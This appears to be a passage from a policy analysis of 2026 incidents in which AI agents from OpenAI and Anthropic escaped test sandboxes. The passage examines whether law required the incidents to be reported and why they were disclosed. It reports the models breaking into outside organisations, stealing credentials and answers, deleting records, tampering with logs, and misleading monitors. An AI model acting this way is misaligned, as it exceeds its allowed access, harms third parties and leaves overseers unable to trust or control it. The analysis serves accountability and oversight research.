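Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, found three incidents and published them within a week. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic explained in its September statement that it had relied on an AI agent to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. Staff found the missed runs in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

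Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, saying that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now thought the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

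Another difference between the two statements got less attention. According to the July statement, the model Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September statement, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. On 10 August, Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told Californian legislators that "no customer data was affected" (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)). She may have meant Anthropic's own customers, but a legislator could easily have taken her to mean anyone's.

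A strict liability offence could have covered Anthropic's July statement, which gave the wrong month for the earliest incident and an explanation that the company later abandoned. A law worded like the English hospital duty probably would not have, because that duty requires providers to disclose only what they know at the time. Such a law might still have applied to the deleted records if someone at Anthropic already knew about them in July, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did.

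### Did California require a report?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), concluded in July that California arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody had died or suffered an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered each part of it:

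- The model must have used deception against its developer. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might simply have used every means available. At that point, nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide it.
- The deception must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so this condition was arguably met.
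- The incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because a break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is a long way from mass casualties.

In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED reads the exception for tests more broadly, as exempting the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the wording better, since the law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior".

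The argument for a duty to report became stronger on 26 August, when the outside investigators revealed the attempts to tamper with logs. The same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which a prosecutor could quote as evidence of increased risk. On 10 August, before the evidence of tampering came out, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, had told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

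Anthropic's incidents show that the duty can depend heavily on a developer's diagnosis of its own model. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, so on its account the deception category does not apply. But it also found weak signs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, did not fully believe its own statements about being in a simulation. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old records, Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that it was doing no real harm. A regulator with the same evidence might call that deception, but California's short incident form would not provide that evidence.

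California may change the definition. The governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI wants developers to report any case in which a model gets around their controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed.

### Did the EU require one?

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the Hugging Face incident may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody had died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing public pointed to a serious breach of fundamental rights. The only harm left in the definition was "serious harm to property". If property means physical objects, as it seems to in the rules on AI systems, copying a company's data and credentials does not qualify.

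The European Commission interprets the duty more broadly. Its guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows that the model can also be the attacker, though the guidelines could be read as covering only attacks on the model. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, calls for a report even if the model led to the breach only indirectly. Courts need not follow the guidelines or the code, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its interpretation risks enforcement action.

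Whether the Act applied also depended on which models took part. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the damage, was not on that market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. LawAI thinks this probably brought the whole incident under the Act, though that is uncertain because the agents had escaped before the release. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better legal argument for not telling the AI Office.

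OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but LawAI reports that OpenAI did not tell the office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the break-in at the Australian health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not the RubyGems one. Another possible reason is that Hugging Face had already made its incident public.

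### What the authorities have received

There is no public count of the incident reports California has received. Developers file them through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The law provides only for annual totals without names, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". There does not seem to be a public count for the European AI Office either.

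American prosecutors have mostly had to ask for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that 15 states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI. It also says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, which is wrong if OpenAI's account is right, so outside accounts of an incident aren't necessarily more accurate than the developer's. Alabama and California also opened investigations. OpenAI promised to give the relevant authorities its technical report, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes, but the company had chosen what to put in it.

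The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. Their argument looks stronger for Anthropic, whose incidents all happened in routine pre-release tests, than for OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 Sol during the incident. But the Act requires developers to test their most capable models, including by attacking them, and it would be odd if it didn't cover accidents caused by those tests. LawAI also cites the view that a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of the model's development, although the Commission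 can enforce this only after the launch.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, so any fine for failing to report them may be hard to defend. But the companies do risk fines if they give misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests, a risk that their blog posts did not carry under the Act.

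### Why the companies disclosed

Hugging Face's disclosure probably explains much of why OpenAI disclosed so quickly. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in and told law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. By 20 July, OpenAI very likely could not have kept its role secret, so the prospect of customers' anger at a cover-up could have been enough to persuade it to disclose, even without a legal penalty.

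Outside pressure also seems to have led OpenAI to disclose more details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, described growing calls for a fuller account three days after the first statement, and OpenAI added to that statement four days later. This doesn't prove that the pressure worked, because OpenAI had already promised to publish more.

Anthropic's case is better evidence that a developer will sometimes disclose when it could have kept quiet. The organisations its models broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic could have notified them privately. But OpenAI had just made such incidents less shocking, and journalists were bound to ask other developers whether they had any. Anthropic could also compare itself favourably with OpenAI, and in its July statement it pointed out that its own models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited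 an unknown flaw to escape. One analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* mocked the announcement as boasting.

The September statement is hard to explain as marketing, because in it Anthropic added another incident and withdrew the more flattering account of the others. Some of its staff probably believed that the public should know. They also knew that METR would read the records. Anthropic had agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information, so any incident it left out might have been discovered anyway.

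OpenAI also made one disclosure that is harder to attribute to another company's announcement. KQED reports that on 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face statement, OpenAI revealed that it had paused a different model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone might have noticed the post, but nobody seems to have forced OpenAI to explain it.

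Fear of regulation may partly explain the disclosures. The European Commission was about to gain the power to impose fines, and OpenAI did report to the AI Office. This explanation is weaker in the United States, where the law probably did not require the break-ins to be reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's support for stricter rules after the incident. A company that has already accepted the drawbacks of disclosing has an interest in making its rivals disclose too, so OpenAI's support could be both sincere and commercially useful.

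### The incidents nobody has published

Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the record of 2026 is "selected by disclosure". It contains only incidents that a developer chose to publish or that somebody outside noticed. The organisations that Anthropic contacted might never have known about the incidents if Anthropic had not looked, or had looked and said nothing. KQED also points out that developers that have announced no incidents may still have had some.

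Anthropic's two searches give a rough idea of how many incidents it might still be missing. The first search found three, and the second found those three and one more. Researchers use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of wild animal populations. If the second search found everything the first did, few incidents probably remain. But the method assumes that the searches were independent, and Anthropic used AI to review the records both times. The AI reviewer could easily miss the same incident twice, just as Mythos 5's reasoning misled the new monitors.

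AISI's results are more useful in one respect, because it published both the total number of runs and the number that went wrong, which was about 8% of the total. Anthropic's July figures come to 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable, because AISI gave its agents internet access and counted many kinds of unsanctioned action, while Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations. To judge whether another developer plausibly had nothing to report, a regulator would need to know how many test runs the developer had done, how many of them could reach the internet, and how the runs were checked.
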